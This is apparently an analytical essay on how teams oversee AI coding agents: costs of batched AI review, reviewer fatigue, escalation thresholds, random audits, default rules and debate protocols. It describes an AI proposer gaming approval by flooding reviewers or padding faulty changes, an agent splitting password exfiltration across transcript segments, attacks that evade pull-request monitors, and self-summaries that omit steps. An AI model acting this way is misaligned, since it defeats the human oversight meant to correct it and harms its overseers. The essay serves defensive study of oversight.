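In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets. Six models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per prompt, and batching cut token costs by more than 80%. Accuracy fell sharply for two small GPT-5 models at 250 tweets or more. The researchers recommend batches of 25 to 100.

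These results are compatible with Xie and Alanwar's, because accuracy can stay the same while many decisions change. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 of 100 proposals wrong when it sees them separately and a different 20 wrong when it sees them together. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but 40 verdicts have changed. Those changes may not matter to a researcher counting opinions in thousands of tweets, but they matter more at an approval gate, where each verdict decides whether a particular action goes ahead.

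Reviewing items separately isn't always more accurate than reviewing them in batches. In four of ten combinations of model and task, when the majority verdict from 15 batches differed from the separate verdict, the majority verdict matched the human label more than half the time. None of the models tested exceeded 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may be steadier.

Asking an AI reviewer many questions in one prompt can also make it less accurate. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), AI judges were less accurate in seven of eight settings when they checked all the criteria on a list in one prompt instead of one at a time. The smaller of the two judges became more lenient, and a more lenient reviewer would miss more problems. For most models, Pipal and colleagues found little loss with up to ten questions per prompt but a larger loss with 25. Padding a prompt to the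 same length with background text caused no such loss, so the number of questions seems to matter more than the extra words.

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) reached a similar conclusion using lists of items. They chose tasks that 16 models could do well one item at a time, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and then asked for a total across the whole list. Success rates declined slightly at 20 to 100 items, dropped noticeably above 200, and fell below 20% at 2,000. Adding enough irrelevant sentences to more than double the length of each item made little difference to these rates.

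Part of that collapse follows from the scoring, which counted an answer as right only if the total was exact. A model that gets each item right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right. But some failures were much larger than such a small error rate would produce. When the models had to list every verdict, Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 wrong verdicts in the runs where it made any mistake.

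Models also left items out in 171 of 4,620 runs, and they suggested splitting the list in only 27 of those. Software that sends proposals to a reviewer in batches should therefore check that every proposal received a verdict, and treat a missing verdict as a refusal or a reason to try again.

### What separate calls cost

Most of the saving from batching comes from sending the instructions once instead of with every item. Caching now offers much of the same saving, because providers charge less for text the model has recently processed. Xie and Alanwar report that cached text costs at most a tenth of the normal input price on Anthropic's models and on OpenAI's from GPT-5.6 on.

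Let $S$ be the length of the shared instructions, $L$ the length of one proposal, $k$ the number of proposals in a batch, and $c$ the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price. Leaving out the reviewer's own output and the one-off cost of creating the cache, the input cost per proposal is

$$cS + L \quad\text{for separate calls,}\qquad \frac{S}{k}+L \quad\text{for a batch without caching.}$$

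Suppose the 5,000-token quick check in the running example consists of 4,000 tokens of instructions and 1,000 tokens about the proposal. Without caching, checking each proposal in a separate call costs 5,000 input tokens per proposal. If cached instructions are billed at a tenth of the normal price, that falls to the equivalent of 1,400 tokens. Checking proposals in batches of 25 costs 1,160 tokens per proposal, so with caching, separate calls add about a fifth to the input cost.

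For the careful check of 50,000 tokens, separate calls and batching cost almost the same. If 4,000 of those tokens are instructions, a separate call with caching costs the equivalent of 46,400 tokens, and a batch costs 46,160 per check. Batching would save about half of one percent but put more than a million tokens into a single context.

The instructions have to come before the proposal for caching to work, and providers cache only text above a minimum length, from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

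### Shorter inputs, reminders and more reasoning

Savinov advises leaving out irrelevant text. The padding in Chen and colleagues' experiment did little harm, but it consisted of sentences such as "The grass is green", which are easy to ignore. A coding session is full of harmless commands that look much like the dangerous one, so removing them may help more. A short report of what a command changed, like the one Caper gives its reviewer, removes most of the log while keeping the evidence. But cutting text blindly can remove the user's original limits or the step that explains a later command.

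Repeating the instructions adds little to a transcript's length. A 200-token reminder after every 10,000 tokens adds 10,000 tokens to a 500,000-token transcript, or 2%. The reminders keep the question close to the material under review, but they don't reduce the number of events the model has to connect.

Asking models to reason step by step can also help. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tested models on long online discussions, it raised the average score of Claude Opus 4.7 from 60.0 to 66.7 and that of GPT-5 from 58.3 to 60.8, but left Claude 4's unchanged. Reasoning is expensive because output costs more than input. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost as much as reading another 50,000 tokens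 of transcript.

### Re-reading everything or reviewing segments

A reviewer that waits until the end of a session can't prevent anything, so a team may want it to look at regular intervals. It can then re-read the whole transcript each time or read only the part added since the last review. If a transcript grows by $m$ tokens between reviews and there are $N$ reviews, the two methods read

$$m\,\frac{N(N+1)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad mN$$

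tokens respectively. For a session of 500,000 tokens with a review every 25,000, $N$ is 20. The table uses Fable 5.2's input price and leaves out the instructions and the reviewer's output.

| Method | Tokens read | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| One review at the end | 500,000 | 4.00 |
| Re-reading everything, no caching | 5,250,000 | 42.00 |
| Re-reading everything, old text cached at a tenth of the price | 5,250,000 | 7.80 |
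| Separate segments | 500,000 | 4.00 |
| Segments with 10,000 tokens of background each | 700,000 | 5.60 |

The background in the last row could include the user's request, a record of earlier findings and the end of the previous segment. With the running example's budget of 12 million tokens a day, the team could re-read two such sessions in full or review 17 in segments with background.

Caching makes re-reading much cheaper if the cache hasn't expired between reviews, but the cost still grows faster than the transcript. For a session twice as long, reviewed at the same interval, re-reading would cost $164 without caching and $23.60 with it, while reviewing segments with background would cost $11.20. The last reviews would also involve a million tokens of context, with or without caching.

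*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) gives some evidence that dividing the material can work. It trained a small open model to split a long document among several agents and compared it with GPT-5.4, which read each document in one call. On a test of tracking many items, the small model did worse on short documents but matched GPT-5.4 on those longer than 40,000 tokens.

Frequent reviews also create more chances for a false alarm. If each of 20 reviews has an independent 1% chance of flagging harmless work, about 18% of harmless sessions will be flagged at least once. An agent can also do a lot of damage in the 25,000 tokens between reviews, so irreversible commands still need a check before they run.

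### What separate segments can miss

A reviewer can spot some dangers only by reading several segments together. An agent might copy stored passwords into a file called notes.txt in the third segment and send that file to an outside server in the twelfth. A reviewer that reads only the twelfth would see an ordinary file transfer. Similarly, if the user says at the start that the agent must not touch the shared server, a reviewer that reads later segments without that instruction can miss a violation.

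Giving a reviewer the full history isn't always enough either. Xu describes research by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which an attacker spread a harmful change over several pull requests. Monitors that received more of the past changes were still easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between pull requests cut the attacker's evasion rate from 93% to 47%.

A session reviewer could keep a similar record of which sensitive files the agent has read, where it has copied their contents, and what the user has forbidden. The reviewer or ordinary software should write this record, because an agent that summarizes its own work can leave out an important step.

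Even an honest summary loses detail. OpenAI acknowledges that a coding agent can lose the reason a fix failed, or how a component behaves, each time it compresses its history. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes in Codex and search its earlier context for anything the notes left out. A reviewer with the same kind of access could read short segments by default and look up an earlier command when a later one depends on it. But it would search only if it suspected a connection, so it could miss a harmful file with an innocuous name.

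## Deciding which proposals get a full review

Each harmless proposal a person reads leaves less attention for a dangerous one later in the queue. So when reviewers can't examine every proposal fully, sending them everything for a quick look may not be the safest choice.

### When reviewing more catches less

Emre Turan modelled this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, published in June 2026. In the model, an automatic guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets actions below a threshold run, and escalates the rest to one person. That person catches every dangerous action among the first $C$ items and then becomes less reliable. At item number $\ell$, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

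$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr).$$

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 items has a reliability of 1 up to the 25th item, 0.5 at the 50th, and 0.2 from the 65th onwards, where the reviewer approves four of every five dangerous actions.

If the guard escalates more, it lets fewer dangerous actions run by itself, but the reviewer tires sooner. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 labelled actions and looked for the escalation rate that let the least danger through:

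| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | The same, escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions to a tiring reviewer is safer only if the guard is good at picking out the dangerous ones. Suppose the actions reach the reviewer in random order. With a capacity of 25, the formula gives an average catch rate of about 48% over 125 actions and 65% over 80. Turan's set contains 83 dangerous actions, so escalating all 125 actions catches about 40 of them. Escalating 80 actions catches more only if at least 63 of them are dangerous. If the guard picked 80 at random, about 53 would be dangerous and the reviewer would catch only 34.

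The result comes from a simulation in which no person reviewed any of the actions. Turan acknowledges that the result's shape follows directly from the assumed fatigue curve. The percentages are also high because two-thirds of the actions in the test set count as dangerous. Of those 83 dangerous actions, 52 only needed someone's approval, such as discarding work that hadn't been uploaded, so letting one through would not always cause harm.

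The labels are one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three different roles, the three sets of labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role and 45 in the cautious one. A team that sets a threshold is therefore also choosing how much risk to accept.

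Turan also looked for the best threshold without modelling reviewer fatigue, counting a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. The resulting threshold was so low that almost everything would be escalated. A team that tests its guard carefully but assumes a perfect reviewer could easily reach the same conclusion.

### Earlier models of tired and overloaded experts

Turan credits the main ideas to research on *learning to defer*, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a human expert. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated experts who warm up and then tire as they work through cases. Dividing the cases between the expert and the AI did better than either alone when the expert tired, but brought no clear gain over giving them all to one of the two when the expert stayed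 above 80% accuracy throughout.

Zhang and colleagues also used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. That decline is much gentler than the one Turan assumed. If Turan's reviewer tired at this rate and then stayed at 66%, they would catch about 59 of the 83 dangerous actions when all 125 actions were escalated. They would catch no more than that when only 80 were escalated, even if all 80 were dangerous.

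This comparison depends on the relative decline, which may be steeper for permission prompts. Among the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment, the refusal rate late in a session was less than a third of the early rate, although fatigue may not explain the whole difference. Full escalation could therefore backfire for permission prompts, but nobody has measured a fatigue curve for them that would show whether it does.

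*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) came closer to real behaviour by replaying the answers of three people who had labelled images. Its system learns how each person's accuracy usually changes over a session and adjusts when recent answers depart from that pattern. It was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points more accurate than a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations, removing recent answers from the system's inputs lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern.

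A system that stops sending cases to a tired expert can't detect when the expert has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending one occasionally to check. They also warn that employers could use the accuracy records to monitor workers, and that taking cases away from people reduces human oversight if the AI is wrong.

Experts can also run short of time without being tired. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) simulated nine fraud analysts who had different strengths and limited workloads. Picking the best analyst for each case separately could send every case to the same person, so their software assigned a whole batch of cases at once. This reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

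A coding agent's command often can't wait for a batch to fill. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes escalation as a budgeted decision that the system makes as cases arrive, so reviewer attention used in the morning is not available in the afternoon. It cites a 2025 experiment in which targeted escalation improved the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight at the same 1% false alarm rate.

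### Confining actions before choosing among them

Choosing what to review is easier when few proposals need approval, as with OpenAI's sandbox. Limiting what an agent can do also protects against mistakes in judgement. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete a table, however convincing its request.

Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. If the limits get in the way too often, users may remove them. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who switch to a mode with no sandbox restrictions. They also found a settings file with a standing permission to start another Codex session without the usual safeguards.

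Work inside a sandbox can still be faulty or harmful. An agent can write a security hole into a project file without asking to leave the sandbox, so the code needs review before it reaches users.

### Sorting by severity, reversibility and uncertainty

The proposals that remain differ greatly in how much a review is worth. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposal is faulty, $s$ the chance that a full review finds the fault, $H$ the harm this would prevent, and $v$ the cost of the review. If all costs are in minutes of work, the expected gain from a review is

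$$p\,s\,H - v.$$

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and finds 90% of faults. An ordinary change with a 5% chance of a two-hour bug isn't worth a full review, because the expected benefit is only 5.4 minutes. A database command with a 0.1% chance of causing 500 hours of damage is worth reviewing, because the expected benefit is 27 minutes. When there isn't time for every worthwhile review, the team should start with those that offer the most benefit per minute, $p\,s\,H/v$, where $p$ is the chance of a fault, $s$ is the share of faults a review finds, $H$ is the damage in minutes, and $v$ is the review time in minutes.

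Estimates of harm can be fairly coarse. Anthropic graded past sessions on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 was a reversible change to local files, 7 was deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to the whole company. Some products handle each level of risk differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three tiers in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk operations entirely, so those operations take up no reviewer's time.

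Reversibility lowers the harm only if someone notices the problem in time and can repair it completely. People can restore a deleted file from a backup, but they can't take back an email that someone has read. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, which suggests that people could review every irreversible action. In the running example, that would be 8 of the 1,000 daily proposals, which would take two of the team's 60 hours. Identifying those 8 reliably is harder, because a command's effects aren't always clear from its text.

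A person's judgement is most likely to change the decision when the AI reviewer is uncertain. If the AI reviewer has strong evidence that an action is forbidden, it can refuse without asking anyone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. The first system was probably worse at recognising which of its answers needed checking.

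The proposer can also provide useful information by reporting its own uncertainty. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments. A proposer can also be confident and wrong, so severe actions should be reviewed even when it reports no uncertainty.

Users may want to decide on some low-risk actions themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must book an airport ride to complete its task. The booking is within the agent's authority, but the user may still want to be asked first. While preparing the study, the researchers had a model sort 18 actions, and it escalated 10, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task.

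In the running example, sorting proposals by risk can greatly increase the number of faulty ones the team finds. Suppose an AI check puts 200 of the 1,000 proposals in a high-risk group that contains 8 of the 10 faulty ones. The team can fully review all 200 and a random 40 of the other 800. On average, the team would examine about 8.1 faulty proposals and find 7.3 of them, compared with 2.2 from full reviews of a random 240 and 4.2 from short reviews of everything. If the check were no better than chance, the high-risk group would contain only 2 of the faulty proposals on average, and the team would again find 2.2.

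### Reviewing a plan instead of each step

Reviewing a plan can replace dozens of separate decisions and lets users correct a misunderstanding before the agent has done any work. Users also seem more willing to push back on plans than on single prompts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar approach for the end of a task, in which the agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together.

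*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent runs two checks. Before carrying out a plan, it looks for unresolved choices that matter and asks the user about them. Before reporting back, it reviews the results if it has carried out a plan, made at least ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. These checks can improve what the user sees, but they don't replace an independent reviewer because the agent does them itself.

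A sound plan can still lead to a harmful action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later command. For example, someone who approves a plan to delete old branches may not realize that the command will delete them from the shared server. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do.

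The agent may also encounter hidden instructions after the user has approved the plan. In the invoice scenario that Hossain and colleagues tested, a supplier's note changed what the agent put in the auditor's file. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only the files, recipients and kinds of command that the plan names. Software can check each action against that list and send anything not on it to the reviewer. An irreversible step should still get its own approval, given once the reviewer can see the exact command.

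### Auditing a random sample of the rest

Some faulty proposals will look safe to both the guard and the AI reviewer. If people see only the proposals these systems flag, they may never learn what the systems miss. A random audit gives every proposal these systems pass some chance of a full review.

Suppose the team audits each passed proposal with probability $q$, and an agent makes the same mistake in $k$ separate proposals. If the selections are independent, the chance that the team examines at least one of them is

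$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

With $q = 0.24$ and ten instances, the chance that all of them escape is $0.76^{10}$, or about 6%, so the team has about a 94% chance of examining at least one. With both of auto mode's checks in place, the running example's team could audit roughly 24% of the proposals that passed. People would spend 3 of their 60 hours on flagged proposals, and the other 57 hours would cover about 228 of the 988 that passed. If the team could audit only 5%, its chance of examining at least one of ten instances would fall to 40%.

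An audit can miss the fault in a proposal. If an audit finds the fault 90% of the time, the effective value of $q$ is 0.216, and the chance of finding at least one of the ten instances is 91%. Poor audits would do much worse. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal them.

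Random audits give much less protection against a single catastrophic act. With $k = 1$, the formula gives only a 24% chance of examining it, and raising that chance to 94% would mean auditing 94% of all proposals. An audit after the action has run would also be too late to prevent the damage. Random audits therefore suit recurring, repairable mistakes, and catastrophic actions need confinement or approval beforehand.

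Even a recurring mistake usually does some damage before an audit catches it. At an audit rate of 24%, the first instance the team examines is on average about the fourth, so about three have already taken effect. Ten copies of a mistake in one large pull request give the team only one chance to select it. Once the team finds a mistake, it should search earlier proposals for the same fault. The proposer must not be able to predict or influence which proposals the team selects.

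Audits also help the team estimate how many faults its AI reviewer misses, but this takes time when faults are rare. In the running example, an average of 1.7 faulty proposals pass each day and the audit would include about 0.4 of them, or about eight in 20 working days. Eight faults are enough to expose a serious weakness but not to measure the miss rate precisely.

### What happens when nobody reviews a proposal

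Every review system needs a rule for proposals that nobody has examined by the time a decision is due. It can approve them, refuse them or keep them waiting:

| Default | Unreviewed faulty proposal | Unreviewed acceptable proposal | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Takes effect | Takes effect without delay | Low-risk changes that are easy to undo |
| Refusal | Has no effect | Is lost unless the agent finds another way or tries again | Severe or irreversible actions |
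| Delay | Has no effect yet | Takes effect late | Valuable work that can wait |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts harm from delay and inaction as well as from wrong interventions. Approving proposals unread is the better default if the expected harm is less than the expected loss from refusing them. In the low-risk group above, 2 of 800 proposals (0.25%) are faulty. If a fault takes five hours to repair, the expected harm is less than a minute per proposal. Refusing would be worse if it caused even ten minutes of repeated work. For an action that could cause 500 hours of damage, the same 0.25% chance gives an expected harm of 75 minutes, so refusal is the better default.

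According to Anthropic, when a script starts Claude Code without setting a permission mode, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has provided a way to approve it. The developer then has to decide in advance what the agent may do unattended.

A delayed proposal can still be approved or refused, but someone has to review it eventually. If the load ratio stays above 1, the queue never clears, and any proposals left at the end are in effect refused. A rule that approves anything nobody has objected to within a day is approval by default with a waiting period. If the agent acts first and asks afterwards, the reviewer can't refuse the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls this notification rather than control when the action is irreversible.

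Refusing or delaying a proposal isn't always safe. For example, refusing the second half of a database migration can leave the system unusable. Before it is overloaded, a team should decide what happens by default to each kind of action when no one can review it in time. It should also review linked steps together.

### The case for approving every action

The best argument for universal human approval is that any sorting method leaves some proposals unseen by people, so its errors are hard to notice. An AI sorter may also share the proposer's blind spots. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing in advance can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, so people need to assess its actions while it works. Someone who approves every action can catch a danger that no rule covers, and a person is always responsible for the decision. On this view, an organisation that can't keep up should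 hire more reviewers or slow the agent down rather than let actions through unread.

This argument is strong where proposals are few and mistakes are severe. Turan's simulation doesn't refute it, because the simulation gives the reviewer more work without more help or rest. With enough reviewers, universal approval could be safer than sorting. In the running example, 42 people who found 90% of faults would miss one fault a day, while ten people using the sorting method above would miss 2.7.

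That advantage depends on the larger team staying alert while 99% of the proposals it reads are acceptable. If its miss rate rose to 27%, it would do no better than the smaller team. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers added to their normal work. Reviewers of agents' proposals might do better or worse, but hiring more of them would leave dangerous proposals just as rare.

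Requiring approval for every action may also lead people to remove the check altogether, as many Claude Code users already turn prompts off. A person's responsibility is weaker than it looks if they have approved hundreds of actions without understanding them. Mitchell and colleagues, who want people to keep meaningful control, recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

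Random audits show people some of the proposals that the sorter passed, which partly addresses the worry about what sorting hides. Audits can't resolve that worry for irreversible actions, where one mistake may be too many. Teams should keep requiring a person to approve every irreversible action, and enforce this through the agent's permissions so that a low risk score can't bypass it.

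## Deliberate flooding and needless complexity

The calculations so far take the number of proposals and the time each one takes to review as given, but the proposer has some control over both. If it gains from approval, and hurried reviewers approve more, it can benefit from submitting more proposals or making each one harder to check.

In the running example, ten reviewers spend 3.6 minutes on each of 1,000 proposals and miss about 5.8 of the 10 faulty ones. If the AI system adds 1,000 harmless proposals a day, each proposal gets 1.8 minutes, and the reviewers miss about 7.6. Doubling the time it takes to understand each proposal has the same effect. In the formula for missed faults, $e^{-\kappa r}$, flooding halves the minutes $r$, while complexity halves the rate $\kappa$ at which a reviewer finds faults. The team would see a flood in its daily count of proposals, but would notice added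 complexity only if it timed careful reviews again.

### Training that rewards approval

An AI system can end up flooding reviewers or submitting needlessly complex proposals without any plan to deceive. Training alone can cause this if it rewards whatever reviewers approve, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

Suppose a model writes half of its faulty changes concisely and pads the other half, and reviewers approve 40% of the concise ones and 60% of the padded ones. If each round of training makes a style more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, the ratio of padded to concise faulty changes grows by half each round. After five rounds, 88% of the faulty changes are padded. Real training is less regular, but the model doesn't need to represent that padding hides faults for padding to become more common. The number of proposals can grow in the same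 way if training rewards each approved proposal and doesn't penalize refused ones.

Developers can reduce this pressure by scoring results instead of approvals, as long as someone can verify the results. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on a method for supervising AI, Barnes and Christiano expect that when nobody can verify them, almost any reward scheme will favour the answer that sounds plausible to supervisors over the one the model believes is best.

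### When complexity pays

Padding can also backfire, because a reviewer may reject a proposal they don't understand. *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex* (Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco, 2023) models when padding helps a proposal pass and when it backfires. The model was developed with banks and politicians in mind, but it also describes an approval gate.

A designer privately decides whether to make a good or a bad product, and whether to simplify it or make it more complex. The approver sees how complex the product is, but not whether the designer made it so or the subject is naturally difficult. The approver then examines the product and gets a signal that it is good or bad, which is wrong with probability $\chi$. $\chi$ rises with the product's complexity, from 0 (the signal is always right) to 1/2 (it is no better than a coin toss). The designer earns something only if the approver accepts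 the product, and earns more if it is bad, perhaps because good products cost more to make.

Let $w_G$ and $w_B$ be what the approver gets from accepting a good or a bad product, and $w_0$ what they get from refusing. They should accept if the probability that the product is good is at least

$$\omega = \frac{w_0 - w_B}{w_G - w_B}.$$

Suppose 90% of a proposer's proposals are good, and ignore for now any link between complexity and quality. If a bad proposal does as much harm as a good one does good, and refusing is worth nothing, $\omega$ is 1/2. A bad signal then lowers the probability that a proposal is good to 1/2 or less only if $\chi$ is at most 10%, so the reviewer approves anything more complex, whatever the signal. If a bad proposal does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, $\omega$ is 0.99. A good signal then raises the probability to at least 0.99 only if $\chi$ is below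 about 8%, so the reviewer refuses anything more complex, whatever the signal.

Complexity thus leads to approval when the approver would have said yes without looking, and to refusal when they would have said no. What it reveals about quality depends on how much the approver trusted the designer to begin with:

| Trust before examining | Good products | Bad products | What extra complexity suggests |
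|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Simplified | Simplified | Nothing |
| Intermediate | Simplified | Made complex | Poor quality |
| High | Made complex | Made complex | Nothing |

When the approver's trust is low, even the designer of a bad product simplifies it, because it can be approved only if the approver examines it and gets the wrong impression. When trust is high, even the designer of a good product prefers complexity, because a close look could only lead to a mistaken refusal. At intermediate levels of trust, some designers of the same kind of product simplify and others don't. In equilibrium, good products are never more complex than bad ones, so an approver has no reason to take complexity as a sign of quality.

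The model also predicts that when the approver needs the product more, products become worse and more complex. When the designer's interests move close enough to the approver's, products become better but also more complex, because a trusting approver looks less closely. A team therefore can't tell from longer proposals alone whether its agent is getting worse. The model predicts better and simpler products when the approver can easily turn to another designer, which is an argument for letting a reviewer ask a second system for an alternative.

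In Asriyan and colleagues' model, designers would make only good, simple products if simplifying a product let the approver learn its quality for certain. A certificate comes closest to providing that certainty. The model assumes a rational approver who considers one product at a time, so it covers neither fatigue nor flooding. Asriyan and colleagues find the model consistent with evidence on complex financial products and Italian legislation, but they don't test it directly.

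### Flaws that neither side can find

One way to deal with a complex proposal is to reward a second AI system for attacking it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a method in which two AI systems take turns making short statements, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The person doesn't have to follow everything, because the debaters narrow the dispute. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large pull request. The critic objects to one function, then to one step inside it, and finally to a claim about which version of a library is in use, which the judge can look up without reading the rest.

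Debate works only if the critic can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could find, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has publicly found its factors, although a quick test proves that it has some. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors below a certain number $X$ and none above it, and therefore none at all. At least one of the first two claims is false, but reliably picking the false one would amount to factoring the number. The honest debater can say only that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the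 proof that the quick test works.

In this case, a judge might notice that the honest proof is much easier to check. Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in the physics debates, where honest and dishonest arguments were both long and depended on many steps. Some honest arguments already had about 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. The judge also couldn't detect dishonesty by looking for arguments that differed from the debater's real reasoning, because honest experts too have to replace their intuitions with steps that a layperson can follow.

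Spot checks work on a long argument only if it can survive a few wrong steps. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge can check 20 at random. If a single wrong step is fatal, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, the judge has about an 88% chance of finding an error in a failed argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or can survive a few errors, and they believe many important decisions lack such an argument.

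### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

A stricter rule would require the proposer to write out every step in a form a person can judge. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even if the system's own computation was short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the critic an easier job. In their protocol, one AI system is the prover and the other is the estimator:

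1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover breaks the question into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and states whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. The two then break that subclaim down in the same way.
4. At the last level, a person judges the claim that remains.

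The prover gets a small initial reward if its answer fits the estimator's first estimate. It then gains points for correctly naming the direction of the estimator's error and loses points for naming the wrong direction, with more points at stake when the error is larger. The prover has to show where the estimator's doubts are misplaced, whereas the critic in the earlier kind of debate had to pick out the flawed step.

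Suppose a conclusion needs all five of its subclaims to be true, and both systems can determine that one is false but not which. The estimator gives each subclaim an 80% chance of being true and rejects the conclusion. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 four times out of five and loses 0.8 otherwise. Its average gain is zero, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw where even it can't find it.

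The paper proves that an estimator with moderately more computation can always produce probabilities that the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. This protects against a dishonest prover. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to all the subquestions and its argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

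For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To reverse the majority, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies, so $\rho$ is 4 however many studies there are. When a conclusion needs all its subclaims, $\rho$ equals their number. With five subclaims, 20% doubt about each can be enough to defeat the conclusion, even if all five are true. The protocol then rejects a correct argument because it can't distinguish it from a false one with the same structure. Mathematical proofs often have this structure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checkable proofs for those parts.

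Another limit is the estimator's computation. Its bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level, so going from five subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by more than 32,000. The guarantee covers average results over many questions, not each verdict, and it depends on the person being right at the last step. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this. The result is theoretical, and how well language models trained this way would behave is still unknown.

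### Floods of comments and stock orders

US agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules and consider them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. State investigators found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to the Associated Press story *New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021). A group funded by the broadband industry spent $4.2 million on a campaign for the repeal that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million opposing it. Investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million.

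A much smaller flood can overwhelm a local body. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) describes more than 20,000 messages opposing fees on gas heaters, sent to a regional air pollution authority that usually receives a handful per agenda item. The authority's staff asked a small sample of the senders whether they had written. Only five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages. The authority acknowledges that this is too few to show how many were fake, but its insiders thought the flood almost certainly influenced the vote. The messages came through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing custom letters. Its chief executive denied that AI wrote these ones and suggested that the three people might have forgotten. Whoever writes them, custom letters are harder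 to screen than form letters, because software can easily group identical text but has more trouble recognising the same argument in thousands of different wordings.

In *quote stuffing*, a trader floods a stock exchange with orders and cancels them almost immediately, before a person could read them. This can slow down everyone else. *Quote Stuffing* (Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness, 2016) found that over 74% of US exchange-listed securities had at least one intense burst of quoting during 2010. During the bursts, trading cost more and prices were more volatile.

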